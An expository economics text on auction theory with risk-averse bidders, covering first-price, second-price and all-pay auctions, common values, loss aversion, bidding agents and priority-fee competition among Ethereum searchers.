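With CARA utility, the risk premium π for z does not depend on what the bidder pays, so every bidder subtracts the same π from her value v and bids as if the prize were certain. To find the equilibrium bids, we can solve the auction without noise, which Eső and White call a "certainty equivalent auction", and then lower every bid by π. CARA bidders are as well off as they would be without the noise, and the seller's revenue falls by π.

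Suppose two bidders have values equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 above a common floor. The floor is high enough that everyone still wants the prize after subtracting the risk premium, and all the figures here measure values and bids from it. Both bidders have CARA utility with ρ = 2. If one unit is $100, this is the same as ρ = 0.02 per dollar. Without noise, the equilibrium bid is

b(v) = (1/ρ) ln[(exp(ρv) − 1)/(ρv)].

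If the noise is normally distributed with variance s, the risk premium is ρs/2, which equals s when ρ is 2.

| Value v | Risk-neutral bid | ρ = 2, no noise | ρ = 2, s = 0.04 | ρ = 2, s = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.130 | 0.090 | 0.030 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.271 | 0.231 | 0.171 |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.421 | 0.381 | 0.321 |
| 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.581 | 0.541 | 0.481 |

Without noise, a risk-averse bidder with the highest value bids 0.58, compared with 0.50 if everyone were risk-neutral. Noise with variance s lowers her bid by s, so risk aversion reduces her bid once s exceeds about 0.081, a standard deviation of 0.28, or $28 when values are spread over $100. For a bidder with a value of 0.5, this happens once s exceeds 0.021. When s is 0.04, risk aversion raises the bids of those with values above about 0.7 and lowers all the others. Without noise, the seller's average revenue is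 0.374 from risk-averse bidders and 0.333 from risk-neutral ones, and this difference disappears when s reaches 0.041.

The risk discount can therefore be much smaller than the risk premium. When s is 0.10, the bidder with the highest value has a risk premium of 0.10, but she bids only 0.019 less than she would if everyone were risk-neutral. An economist who mistook this gap for the risk premium would greatly underestimate her risk aversion. When s is 0.04, she bids more than in the risk-neutral case, and the same economist might conclude that she likes risk.

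Whether risk aversion raises or lowers a bid depends very little on how risk-averse the bidders are. The insurance effect raises the bid by about ρ/2 times the variance of the rival's value, given that it is below the bidder's own. The risk premium lowers the bid by ρ/2 times the forecast variance of the prize. Both effects are proportional to ρ, so the direction of the net effect depends mainly on which variance is larger. For the bidder with the highest value, the two effects cancel when the variance of the prize is 0.083 if ρ is 1, 0.081 if ρ is 2 and 0.071 if ρ is 5.

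The number of bidders matters much more. With five bidders, the one with the highest value bids 0.824 instead of the risk-neutral 0.800, and a noise variance of 0.024 cancels the difference. With ten bidders, the insurance effect is only 0.0075, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.09 cancels it. With many rivals, a bidder with a high value can be fairly sure that the strongest rival's value is just below hers, so she has little uncertainty to insure against. The risk premium for the prize does not depend on the number of bidders.

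Maskin and Riley include prizes of uncertain quality in their comparison of auctions, and the first-price auction still earns the seller more than the second-price auction. But risk aversion can lower bids for such prizes in both auctions. When s is 0.10 in the two-bidder example, average revenue is 0.274 in the first-price auction and 0.233 in the second-price auction, compared with 0.333 when bidders are risk-neutral.

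### Precautionary bidding

CARA is a special case. DARA bidders cut their bids by more than the risk premium, and Eső and White prove that this leaves them better off when the prize is riskier. Eső and White call this precautionary bidding, after precautionary saving, the extra money people put aside when their future income becomes less certain.

The reason is that risk raises the value of an extra dollar. The earlier bidder with logarithmic utility and wealth of 20 expects to win and make 4, leaving her with 24. Suppose a coin toss now raises or lowers the prize's worth by 10, and the price falls by 2 to compensate her. She ends up with 36 or 16, which gives her the same average utility as a sure 24, so winning is as attractive as before. But her marginal utility, which is 1 divided by her wealth, was 0.0417 and now averages 0.0451. Each extra dollar she bids therefore hurts her 8% more,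 and she lowers her bid further. For a CARA bidder, marginal utility is a linear function of utility, so compensating her for the risk returns her marginal utility to its old level and she has no reason to cut her bid again.

The argument about one bidder extends to the equilibrium. With independent private values, a bidder's expected utility is her probability of winning, F(v), times her average utility when she wins. As v rises, her expected utility grows at the rate F(v) times her average marginal utility when she wins, because small changes in her bid have no first-order effect on expected utility at the best bid. If a DARA bidder had the same expected utility with and without noise at some value, her expected utility would be growing faster with noise at that value. Expected utility starts from zero with or without noise, so it must be higher with noise at every value above the lowest.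 Bidders can be better off with a riskier prize only if bids have fallen by more than the risk premium.

However, bearing one risk makes many DARA bidders more averse to others, including the risk of losing the auction, and this encourages them to bid more. Eső and White find that this effect is always weaker than the effect on marginal utility. In their numerical calculations for CRRA bidders, precautionary bidding lowered first-price bids by as much as 10–15% of the actual bid, on top of the reduction due to the risk premium.

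DARA bidders also gain from risk in second-price auctions, but for a simpler reason. A second-price bidder bids the price at which she would be indifferent to winning, so she lowers her bid by the risk premium that applies when she makes no profit. Suppose two bidders with logarithmic utility and wealth of 20 compete for a prize worth 10 on average to one and 6 to the other, and a coin toss adds 10 to its value or subtracts 10. Each lowers her bid by 2.36, to 7.64 and 3.64. The winner pays 3.64 instead of the 6 she would have paid without the coin toss. Because she makes a profit, she is richer than she assumed when choosing her bid, so her risk premium is only 1.97 and the coin toss leaves her better off by 0.39.

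The seller therefore gains by reducing uncertainty about the prize's value, for instance by offering buyers the right to return the prize, even if the seller is as risk-averse as the bidders. The bidders gain if none of them learns more about that value. Eső and White suggest, for example, that oil companies might like to commit publicly to doing no test drilling before a sale.

If bidders gain from risk, riskier auctions should also attract more of them. Eső and White suggest that this could explain why so many people use online auctions to buy goods they have never seen. Extra bidders would push prices back up, so the net effect on the seller is unclear. The effect on entry also depends on whether bidders pay to take part before or after they learn their values. A logging company that has to survey a forest before it can value the timber should favour riskier tracts. But if bidders already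 know their values, those with low values may avoid a risky auction, so entry could rise or fall.

Eső and White leave open when a seller of a risky prize would earn more from more risk-averse bidders. With CARA bidders and independent private values, this happens approximately when the prize's forecast variance is smaller than the average variance of the strongest rival's value, given that the winner has beaten it. DARA bidders cut their bids further in response to risk than CARA bidders do, so the seller's advantage should disappear at a lower level of noise. Laboratory experiments have tested whether people bid in this precautionary way.

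### Which bid is safer?

Pease and Whitmeyer give a test that doesn't require solving the auction. They call one bid safer than another if every bidder who prefers it would still prefer it after becoming more risk-averse, whatever she believes about her rivals and the prize. They show that this is true when the safer bid's payoffs lie between the other bid's payoffs. That is, when the safer bid turns out to be the worse choice, it earns at least as much as the other bid does when that one turns out worse, and when it turns out to be the better choice, it earns no more than the other bid does when that one turns out better.

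In a first-price auction, the higher of two bids is safer if two conditions hold. The first, "winning cannot hurt", is that winning with the higher bid is never worse than losing. The second, "low bids are better winners", is that the lower bid's smallest profit in cases where it is the better choice is at least as large as the higher bid's largest profit in cases where the higher bid is the better choice.

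Suppose a bidder is choosing between bids of 6 and 7. The next table gives her profit if the prize is certainly worth 10, and if it is equally likely to be worth 20 or 0.

| Highest rival bid | Bid 6, worth 10 | Bid 7, worth 10 | Bid 6, worth 20 or 0 | Bid 7, worth 20 or 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 6 | 4 | 3 | 14 or −6 | 13 or −7 |
| Between 6 and 7 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 13 or −7 |
| Above 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

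Suppose the prize is certainly worth 10 to a bidder. If the highest rival bid is below 7, bidding 7 gives her 3, while bidding 6 gives her 4 or 0. If it is above 7, both bids lose, so the higher bid is safer. Pease and Whitmeyer prove that higher bids are safer whenever bidders know what the prize is worth to them and what they would get by losing. They also extend the equilibrium result to cases in which values are correlated and the payoff from losing depends on the bidder's value. In the differential equation, u(v − b) becomes the utility of winning minus the utility of losing, and F and f describe the strongest rival's value given the bidder's own value.

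If the prize is worth either 20 or 0, the higher bid is no longer safer, because a bid of 7 might buy something worthless. The lower bid is not safer either, since it can also win a worthless prize, and it gives up the chance of a profit when the strongest rival bids between 6 and 7. A more risk-averse bidder's choice therefore depends on how likely she thinks each outcome is, which is why the answer in the CARA example depends on the size of the noise.

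Even a small amount of uncertainty about the prize's value is enough to prevent a general ranking of bids. If the prize is worth 9 or 11, a bid of 7 never loses money. But winning with a lower bid does not always earn more, because a bid of 6 earns only 3 when the prize is worth 9, while a bid of 7 earns 4 when it is worth 11. A general ranking has to hold for every possible belief, so the higher bid can fail this test and still be the one that most risk-averse bidders would choose.

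In a second-price auction, the test is conclusive as long as the bidder knows what she would get by losing. The winner pays the highest rival bid, so raising her own bid from 6 to 7 matters only if the highest rival bid is between 6 and 7. In that case, the lower bid leaves her with nothing, which is a certain outcome, while the higher bid wins a prize that might be worth less than its price. The lower bid is therefore always safer. In equilibrium, each bidder still bids the price at which she would be indifferent to winning if she tied with her strongest rival. If she becomes more risk-averse, she no longer accepts the gamble at that price, so her bid must fall (or stay the same, if she knows the prize's worth). Pease and Whitmeyer prove this even when the prize's worth to a bidder depends on her rivals' information, and for auctions of several identical items at a single price.

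The assumption that losing carries no risk may not always hold. For example, a trading firm that needs a head start to unwind a risky position faces uncertainty whether it wins or loses. A higher bid might then reduce its total risk, even under the second-price rule.

### Choosing a risk attitude for a bidding agent

Companies that bid thousands of times a day use software agents and can choose how aggressively the agents bid. Bichler, Ewert and Ockenfels (2025), in *Equilibrium Analysis in Markets with Asymmetric Utility Functions*, study what risk attitude a firm that cares only about average profit would give its agent. They assume two bidders with private values uniformly distributed between 0 and 100 and CRRA utility over profit with parameter c, where a negative c means that the agent likes risk. Since no one had solved these auctions for bidders with different utility functions, they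 used a learning algorithm to find approximate equilibria.

When a risk-neutral firm competes with a risk-averse one with c = 0.2, the risk-averse firm makes an average profit of 16.0 and the risk-neutral firm makes 15.4. If both were risk-neutral, each would make about 16.7. So bidding more aggressively lowers the risk-averse firm's profit, but lowers its rival's more. The risk-neutral firm can do little about this, because when its rival bids any fixed fraction of its value, the firm's best reply is still to bid half its own value, up to the rival's highest possible bid.

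The result reverses when the firms choose their agents' risk attitudes before the auctions begin. If the rival's agent is risk-neutral, a firm earns 16.75 with a risk-neutral agent and 17.11 with a risk-seeking agent that has c = −0.25. If the rival's agent has c = −0.25, the firm earns 18.00 with a risk-neutral agent and 18.48 with a risk-seeking one. Both firms therefore choose risk-seeking agents, which bid less, so both firms earn more and the seller earns less. An agent has no reason to bid above its rival's highest possible bid, so when one agent commits to low bids, the other lowers its own highest bids too.

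The exact profit for two risk-neutral bidders is 16.67, so the algorithm's figure of 16.75 is about 0.08 too high. The gains from choosing c = −0.25 are several times larger than this error, but the differences between neighbouring settings often are not. If one firm alone switches from a risk-neutral agent to one with c = −0.05, for example, its profit changes from 16.749 to 16.747. The firms also always choose the most risk-seeking agent that Bichler and colleagues allow, so the calculations do not show how far they would go without that limit.

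In an all-pay auction, where losers also pay their bids, the firms choose the most risk-averse agents available. Bichler and colleagues write that this also increases the firms' profits, but their payoff figures show each firm's profit falling from 16.5 to 14.2.

The advantage of a risk-seeking agent depends on the rival's agent knowing about it and adjusting. A firm that secretly changed its agent's setting would gain nothing from bidding below its best reply. The model also assumes that each firm knows what the prize is worth to it, so it doesn't show which agent a firm would choose for a prize with ex post risk. But it shows that competing firms' software might bid below the risk-neutral equilibrium even when the prize's worth is certain and the firms' owners aren't risk-averse.

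## What changes when the risk lies in what rival bidders know?

In a private-value auction, noise in the prize's worth is the same under every set of rules. In a common-value auction, the winner is also uncertain about her rivals' private signals about the prize's value, and the rules affect how much she learns about them. In an English auction with several bidders, she can infer the others' signals from the prices at which they drop out, and in a second-price auction she can infer the runner-up's signal from the price. In a first-price auction, she learns only that every other signal was lower than hers. The same prize can therefore be riskier to win in one auction than in another.

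### Two CARA bidders

Consider again the two bidders whose prize is worth x₁ + x₂ + noise, with each signal equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with variance s, and both bidders have CARA utility with risk aversion ρ. The noise then lowers the certainty equivalent of winning by (ρ/2)s, whatever the price. (Assume that a common floor, left out of the figures, keeps all bids positive.)

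By the tie rule, a bidder with signal x bids as if the prize were worth 2x plus the noise, so her second-price bid is

b(x) = 2x − (ρ/2)s.

For the first-price auction, suppose the rival bids her own signal y minus (ρ/2)s. If our bidder bids m − (ρ/2)s, she wins whenever y is below m. After allowing for the noise, winning is as good as a sure profit of x + y − m. Since y is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and m, this profit is equally likely to be anywhere between x − m and x. Raising m slightly leaves all these outcomes as they were and adds a few more wins, each with a profit of about x − m. The extra wins are worth having as long as m is below x, so she chooses m = x and bids

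b(x) = x − (ρ/2)s.

In both auctions, the bid is the risk-neutral bid minus the risk premium for the noise. Uncertainty about the rival's signal doesn't affect the bid, even in the first-price auction, where the winner doesn't know that signal. Without noise, every bidder bids x however risk-averse she is, because the argument depends only on whether the extra wins are profitable. Eső and White find the same for CRRA bidders when the prize is worth the average of the two signals. Each bids half her signal at every level of risk aversion they consider.

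When signals are independent and each adds separately to the prize's worth, two effects of risk aversion on a CARA bidder's first-price bid cancel. Her bid is the sum of what she would bid if the prize were worth only her own signal and the certainty equivalent of what her rivals' signals add, given that she has beaten them. For a bidder with signal 1 and ρ = 2, the first part is 0.581, which is 0.081 above the risk-neutral 0.5 because of the insurance effect. The second is 0.419, which is 0.081 below the average of 0.5 because she dislikes not knowing the rival's signal. Her total bid is 1, the same as if she were risk-neutral.

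This exact cancellation is specific to the example. The insurance effect is about ρ/2 times the variance of the strongest rival's signal (given that it is below the bidder's own), scaled up if her own signal counts for more. The opposing effect is about ρ/2 times the variance of everything the rivals' signals add to the prize. These variances are the same when there are two bidders and the prize is worth the sum of their signals. The next table shows how the bid of someone with signal 1 changes in other cases, without noise.

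| Worth of the prize to a bidder with signal x | Risk-neutral first-price bid | Bid with ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x (private value) | 1 | 1.30 |
| 1.5x + 0.5 × rival's signal | 1 | 1.15 |
| x + rival's signal | 1 | 1 |
| x + the signals of two rivals | 1.67 | 1.56 |

The first three rows have the same risk-neutral bids but different risk-averse bids. With a third bidder, two unknown signals add to the prize's value, but the bidder insures only against the stronger of her two rivals, so risk aversion lowers her bid even without noise.

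Risk aversion also lowers the seller's revenue in some auctions. With three risk-neutral bidders, all the usual auctions earn 1.25 on average. With ρ = 2, the first-price auction earns 1.18 and the second-price auction 1.23, while the English auction still earns 1.25 because the last two bidders have already learned the third one's signal. Menicucci (2004) similarly concludes in *Risk aversion in first price auctions with common values* that risk aversion raises a seller's first-price revenue with private values but not in general with common values, because the winner receives something of uncertain worth.

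### When a winner's curse helps the bidders

As with private values, DARA bidders lower their bids by more than the risk premium for the noise. In the two-bidder example, they lower their bids in both auctions by the premium they would demand for the noise if they made no profit. Eső and White prove that DARA bidders gain from extra noise in first-price, second-price and English auctions with affiliated common values.

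They also find that DARA bidders can gain from uncertainty about each other's signals. They compare a common-value auction with a private-value auction that a risk-neutral bidder would find equally attractive. For the two-bidder prize, the prize in the private-value auction is worth only x to a bidder with signal x. In the first-price version, a risk-neutral winner bids x/2 and makes a profit of x/2. In the common-value auction, she pays x for a prize worth x + y, so her profit is y, which is between 0 and x and averages x/2.

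Suppose the bidders have CRRA utility over profit, with c = 0.5. In the private-value auction, the insurance effect raises their bids to 2x/3, leaving the winner a sure x/3. In the common-value auction, they still bid x, and the winner values her uncertain profit y as much as a sure 4x/9. She therefore prefers the common-value auction despite the winner's curse. A CARA bidder with ρ = 2 and a signal of 1 has a certainty equivalent of 0.419 in both auctions.

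As with noise, the reason is that an uncertain profit makes DARA bidders compete less hard. Eső and White also give an example in which bidders with c above about 0.745 prefer the common-value auction even though its prize is worth less on average. The prize is worth the average of the two signals in that auction and the bidder's own signal in the other, so its average worth to the winner is 1/2 and 2/3 respectively.

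This form of CRRA utility exaggerates the effect because it treats the bidder as having no wealth apart from her profit. For a bidder with logarithmic utility, wealth of 1 and a signal of 1, the certainty equivalent of winning the two-bidder prize is about 0.47 with either private or common values, and the common-value auction is better for her by only about 1%. The preference for common values disappears in English auctions, because the winner learns everyone else's signal. It also disappears in second-price auctions with two bidders, because the winner's profit is the difference between the two signals whether values are private or common. The general results assume independent signals.

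If the effect is large enough, it could influence decisions firms make before an auction. Eső and White suggest that two contractors who expect to bid against each other might choose similar production methods. Each one's cost estimate would then be relevant to the other, making the contract more of a common-value prize and the bidding less aggressive. For the same reason, art or wine dealers might choose to serve customers with similar tastes. But these firms would gain only if all bidders correctly allowed for the winner's curse.

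### Many bidders

In *Large common value auctions with risk-averse bidders*, Murto and Välimäki (2014) study common-value auctions as the number of bidders grows without limit. They assume that even the best possible signal doesn't rule out any value of the prize, so the winner remains uncertain about its worth however many rivals she has beaten.

In such an auction many bidders have almost the same information, and competition between them removes the profit. If the price left the winner better off than losing, bidders with nearly identical signals would bid more. The price must therefore make the winner indifferent to buying, given what the price itself reveals about the prize. For CARA bidders, this means

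price = −(1/ρ) ln E[exp(−ρV) | what the price reveals],

where V is the prize's worth and E is an average over its possible values.

The price reveals more about the prize's value in a second-price auction, where it depends on the second-highest signal, than in a first-price auction, where it depends on the highest. Murto and Välimäki multiply each signal's shortfall from the best possible signal by the number of bidders. These scaled shortfalls tend to be small if the prize is valuable, because many bidders then have signals close to the top. In the limit, as the number of bidders grows, the highest signal's scaled shortfall is a random draw from an exponential distribution whose mean depends on the prize's value. The second-highest signal's is the sum of two independent draws from that distribution, so it gives as much information about the prize's value as two observations instead of one.

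Risk-neutral bidders pay the same on average in both auctions, because better information raises and lowers their estimates by equal amounts on average. CARA bidders pay more on average when they have better information. For example, a CARA bidder with ρ = 2 would pay at most 0.28 for a prize equally likely to be worth 1 or 0. If she first received news that was equally likely to move the chance of the prize being worth 1 to 90% or 10%, she would pay at most 0.75 or 0.05, which averages 0.40. Murto and Välimäki use this property to prove that the second-price auction earns at least as much as the first-price auction in the limit, and therefore also with enough bidders.

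There are formulas for average revenue when the prize's worth has a gamma distribution. The next table applies them to an exponential distribution with mean 1, which also has standard deviation 1.

| Risk aversion ρ | First-price revenue | Second-price revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

With ρ = 1, the second-price auction earns about 6% more than the first-price auction. Both earn much less than the prize's average value of 1, so using the second-price auction recovers only about a fifth of the revenue the seller loses to risk aversion. The gap between the two auctions widens at first as ρ rises, then shrinks because extremely risk-averse bidders pay almost nothing in either.

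The ranking doesn't hold for every kind of risk aversion. Murto and Välimäki give an example with a prize worth 1 or 0 and bidders who have CRRA utility with c = 1.5 and wealth of 0.1. Such a bidder would never pay as much as 0.1, because a worthless prize would leave her with nothing. She would pay 0.065 if the prize had a 50% chance of being worth 1, 0.098 if the chance were 90%, and 0.014 if it were 10%. The last two prices average 0.056, which is less than 0.065, so better information lowers the average price and the first-price auction earns more.

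Their other counterexample uses the fact that the highest possible price is greater in the second-price auction, since two very good signals are stronger evidence than one. In the example with an exponential distribution, the highest price risk-neutral bidders would pay is 3 in the second-price auction and 2 in the first-price auction. If bidders were risk-neutral except that any loss beyond 2.5 counted double, they would lower some bids in the second-price auction but none in the first-price auction. Murto and Välimäki note that the utility function can be smoothed to have DARA, so the ranking cannot hold for all DARA bidders either. However, in their calculations with CRRA bidders and a gamma distribution, they found no case where the first-price auction earned more, and they expect the second-price auction to do better in typical cases.

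This is the opposite of the private-value ranking, in which the first-price auction earns more from risk-averse bidders because they bid higher to insure against losing. That advantage disappears as the number of bidders grows, because the price approaches the highest value in either auction. The second-price auction's common-value advantage comes from information about the prize and can remain however many bidders there are. With few bidders and a prize that has both private and common elements, either advantage could be larger. Pease and Whitmeyer similarly note that the two rankings conflict, and they don't attempt a general ranking.

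The auction that earns the seller more is not necessarily worse for the bidders. *Prior-independent Auctions for Risk-averse Agents* (2013) cites Steven Matthews's 1987 result that CARA bidders with private values are indifferent between the two auctions, even though they pay more on average in the first-price auction. In the large common-value auctions, bidders gain nothing from taking part in either auction, so the seller gets all the benefit of the extra information.

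### Loss aversion

Bidders might also avoid risky prizes because they dislike being disappointed. Balzer and Rosato (2018), in *Expectations-Based Loss Aversion in Common-Value Auctions*, assume that a bidder compares what happens with what she expected when she chose her bid, and that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. They call the risk of losing the auction extensive risk and the risk in what the winner gets intensive risk. In their model, the prize is worth the average of all the bidders' signals.

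The results depend on what a bidder counts as a loss. An investor who plans to resell a house may care only about her net profit. In a first-price auction, the risk of losing then makes her bid more, and uncertainty about the house's worth makes her bid less. With two bidders, these effects cancel and everyone bids as if risk-neutral, as CARA bidders do in the two-bidder example without noise. With three bidders and evenly spread signals, the uncertainty has the larger effect, and bids fall below the risk-neutral level.

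A family that wants to live in the house may instead feel the loss of the house and of the money separately. In that case, a bidder with less than an even chance of winning bids less than a risk-neutral one, partly to keep her hopes low. Bidders with high signals may bid more than risk-neutral ones because they expect to win and would find losing painful. A bidder who ignores the winner's curse does the opposite, at least in a second-price auction, overbidding when her signal is low and underbidding when it is high. Whether overbidding occurs at low or high signals could therefore help distinguish the two explanations.

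If the family feels losses of money separately, the first-price auction earns the seller more, because a bidder knows exactly what she will pay if she wins. If the bidder is the investor, the second-price auction may earn the seller more, because the price tends to be higher when the house is worth more, which makes her profit less variable.

Loss aversion could make bidders care about much smaller risks than ordinary risk aversion does. The mean-variance risk premium grows with the square of the spread, while in Balzer and Rosato's model the deduction for an uncertain prize is proportional to the spread. In the earlier example, the profit from a minute of trading had a standard deviation of $100, and a firm with $1 million had a risk premium of half a cent. If that profit were normally distributed, a bidder who was sure of winning and moderately loss averse (0.3 on their scale, which runs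 from 0 for none to 1 for the most they allow) would value the minute at about $17 less than its average profit. But a firm that judged its results by the month instead of by the minute would have much less reason to make this deduction.

The published version of the paper, *Expectations-Based Loss Aversion in Auctions with Interdependent Values* (Balzer and Rosato, 2021), also compares two assumptions about when expectations form. Bidders bid less and are better off if their expectations adjust to a bid they have committed to, for instance by bidding through a proxy, than if their expectations are already fixed when they bid.

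### An unknown number of rivals

All these results assume that bidders know how many rivals they have. Lauermann and Speit point out that bidders often don't. On eBay, for example, a bidder can see how many people have already bid but not how many are waiting to bid in the last few seconds. Lauermann and Speit show that risk-neutral bidders who don't know the number of rivals may behave as if they were buying insurance.

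In one model, the prize is worth either a high or a low amount, and the number of bidders is random. A bidder learns nothing about the prize from winning with the highest possible bid, which beats everyone whatever they know, or with the lowest, which wins only when there are no rivals. The winner's curse is therefore worst for bids in the middle. If the average number of bidders is large enough, this rules out any equilibrium in which bids always rise with signals. In one numerical example, such an equilibrium exists when the average is five bidders but not when it is nine.

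Bidders with different low signals then choose the same bid, which makes them less likely to win a bad prize. Suppose the prize is equally likely to be good or bad, and a random draw decides ties. If the prize is good, few bidders have low signals, so a bidder might tie with one other and win half the time. If it is bad, she might tie with four others and win a fifth of the time. When she wins, the chance that the prize is good is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or 71%. If she bid slightly more, she would win in both cases, and the chance would be only 50%. She may therefore prefer to tie, even though she wins less often.

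When bids can be any amount, no equilibrium exists if the average number of bidders is large enough. Bidders with the lowest signals want to bid just below the common bid, because winning there would be much better news about the prize's value, but there is no highest amount below it. If bids must be in whole cents, most bidders with low signals choose one of two bids a cent apart, while those with high signals still bid more the higher their signals are.

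The reserve price can also have unusual effects. In the example with an average of five bidders and a prize worth 1 or 0, raising the reserve from 0 to 0.2 increases average revenue from 0.426 to 0.433. Everyone still bids, because even the bidder with the lowest signal may have no rivals. At 0.29, revenue is 0.436 and many bidders with low signals bid exactly the reserve. At 0.35, about half of the possible signals are too low to justify bidding, and revenue falls to 0.412.

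If bidders don't know how many rivals they have, a cluster of identical low bids, or a sudden drop in participation when the reserve rises slightly, is therefore not good evidence of risk aversion. Announcing the number of bidders before the auction would remove this uncertainty, but in the same example without a reserve, it would raise the seller's revenue only from 0.4260 to 0.4262.

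## How does risk enter the fees that traders pay for priority?

Traders pay for priority on Ethereum, as on Arbitrum, mostly because prices on automated exchanges lag behind those on centralised exchanges such as Binance. Many automated exchanges are pools of two assets. A pool's price changes only when somebody trades with it, and Ethereum adds a block of transactions only about every 12 seconds. Traders called searchers look for the resulting price gaps and pay to have their transactions executed first.

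Suppose a pool holds 10,000 ether and $30 million in a token linked to the dollar. A simple pool keeps the product of the two amounts constant, and its price is their ratio, here $3,000 per ether. If ether rises to $3,030 on Binance, a searcher can buy about 34.7 ether from the pool, sell it on Binance and make $365 after the pool's 0.3% fee. A second searcher who then made the same purchase would lose about $360, because the first purchase raised the pool's price. Searchers therefore often set their transactions to fail, or "revert", if someone else has traded first.

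The order of the two trades determines which risk a searcher takes. If she sells on Binance first, she knows her profit as long as the pool trade succeeds, but if it fails, she has sold ether that she did not buy, which is inventory risk. If she waits for the pool trade to succeed before selling on Binance, a failure leaves her with no position. However, the value of the prize is then uncertain, and the $365 is only a forecast, because the price on Binance can move before she sells. Either way, she may owe a fee for a failed transaction.

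### Paying for a failed transaction

On Ethereum, the fee per unit of computation consists of a base fee, which is the same for everyone in the block and which the system destroys, and a priority fee, which the sender chooses and which goes to the block builder. A reverted transaction stops early, so it pays less, usually 10–20% of what a successful trade with a pool would pay, according to *Quantifying the Value of Revert Protection* (Zhu, Wan and colleagues, 2024). A searcher can avoid the priority part by paying the builder directly within the transaction instead, since a failure cancels that payment. Some builders offer "revert protection", leaving failed transactions out of the block so that failing costs nothing.

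Bidding for priority is close to a first-price auction when traders have revert protection. Without it, losers pay part of their bids, or all of them in the extreme case of an all-pay auction.

Suppose two searchers compete for a prize whose value is normally distributed with mean 1 and variance 0.1, and both have the same information about it. Both have CARA utility with ρ = 2, so the prize has a certainty equivalent of 0.9. If losers pay nothing, both searchers bid 0.9. If one bid less, the other would gain by bidding slightly more than that, and winning with a bid above 0.9 gives lower expected utility than losing.

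If losers pay their bids in full, no pair of fixed bids is stable. A searcher who knew her rival's bid would either beat it by a tiny amount or stay out, and if she stayed out, her rival would bid almost nothing. Each searcher therefore has to choose her bid at random. Let G(b) be the probability that the rival bids less than b. A CARA searcher wants to make the average of exp(−2 × payoff) as small as possible, and staying out gives exactly 1. Winning with a bid of b gives exp(−2(0.9 − b)), and losing gives exp(2b). The lowest bid that she might make always loses, so it must be zero and leave her no better off than staying out. She must be equally content with all her possible bids, which means that for each of them

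G(b) · exp(−2(0.9 − b)) + [1 − G(b)] · exp(2b) = 1.

Dividing by exp(2b) and rearranging gives

G(b) = (1 − exp(−2b)) / (1 − exp(−1.8)), for b between 0 and 0.9.

The average bid is the area between G and 1 over this range, which is 0.9 + 0.5 − 0.9/(1 − exp(−1.8)), or 0.32, so the two searchers together pay 0.64 on average. Risk-neutral searchers would draw their bids uniformly between 0 and 1 and pay an average of 1 in total.

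Risk aversion lowers the seller's revenue here for two reasons. Searchers bid less because the prize's value is uncertain, and less still because they might pay and get nothing. The next table gives the average total payment and includes a case in which losers pay 20% of their bids.

| Share of the bid that losers pay | Risk-neutral searchers | ρ = 2, prize certain to be worth 1 | ρ = 2, prize with variance 0.1 |
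|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

In a first-price auction with private values, a risk-averse bidder bids more to insure against losing. In an all-pay auction, a higher bid makes losing less likely but more expensive. More competition does not help the seller. With very many searchers and losers paying in full, the total payment falls to about 0.57. Economists noticed the same effect in lobbying, where losers cannot recover what they spent. *Efficient rents 2 free entry and efficient rent seeking* predicts that the more risk-averse the contestants are, the further their total spending falls below the value of the prize.

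In the example where losers pay in full, the two searchers keep 0.36 on average, but this profit only compensates them for the risk, so they are no better off than if they had stayed out.

The result depends on the searchers having the same information. With private values, *All-Pay Auctions with Weakly Risk-Averse Buyers* (Fibich, Gavious and Sela, 2004) finds that risk aversion lowers the bids of buyers with low values and raises those of buyers with high values, so the seller can gain or lose. A buyer who values the prize highly expects to win, so a higher bid still serves mainly to insure her against losing. *Auctioning risk* (Klose and Schweinzer, 2019) finds the same pattern when bidders dislike variance, and the seller gains in the examples that *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) solves numerically.

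The theory also predicts more low bids than real people make. In the example, bids near 0 are six times as likely as bids near 0.9. In *Bimodal bidding in experimental all-pay auctions*, Ernst and Thöni (2013) ran laboratory auctions for a prize of known common value and found that very low and very high bids were both much more frequent than those in between. They conclude that standard risk preferences cannot explain this pattern.

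### Does protecting losers pay?

Zhu and colleagues study only the risk of failed execution. In their model, any number of risk-neutral searchers compete for a prize of known value V. The winner pays the base fee g plus her priority fee, and the losers pay a share of each.

With full protection, at least two searchers bid V − g, and they pay V in total. Without it, each searcher sometimes stays out, and occasionally nobody bids and the opportunity goes unused. If N searchers compete and losers pay a share r of the base fee, each stays out with probability

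p = [rg / (V − g + rg)]^(1/(N−1)),

and the average total payment is (1 − pᴺ)V. When V is 10, g is 1 and r is 10%, the payment is 9.91 with 20 searchers and never falls below 9.89 however many there are. The loss is much larger when the opportunity barely covers the base fee. If V is 1.5 and r is 20%, the payment is 1.38 with two searchers and approaches 1.07 as their number grows.

In this model, the total payment does not depend on the share of the priority fee that losers pay. Searchers make no profit on average, so their payments equal the whole prize on average whenever at least one of them bids. The losers' share also doesn't affect whether a searcher bids, because a searcher can always choose a priority fee of zero. This result depends on risk neutrality. In the earlier table, risk-averse searchers pay less in total as the losers' share rises, even without a base fee, so a builder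 who faces them has an extra reason to offer protection.

Protection also has a cost, because the builder has to run a transaction to find out whether it fails. Zhu and colleagues show that if the builder bears this cost, some penalty for failure can be profitable, because it discourages hopeless attempts. If the cost is small, charging every searcher a fixed fee for protection earns more.

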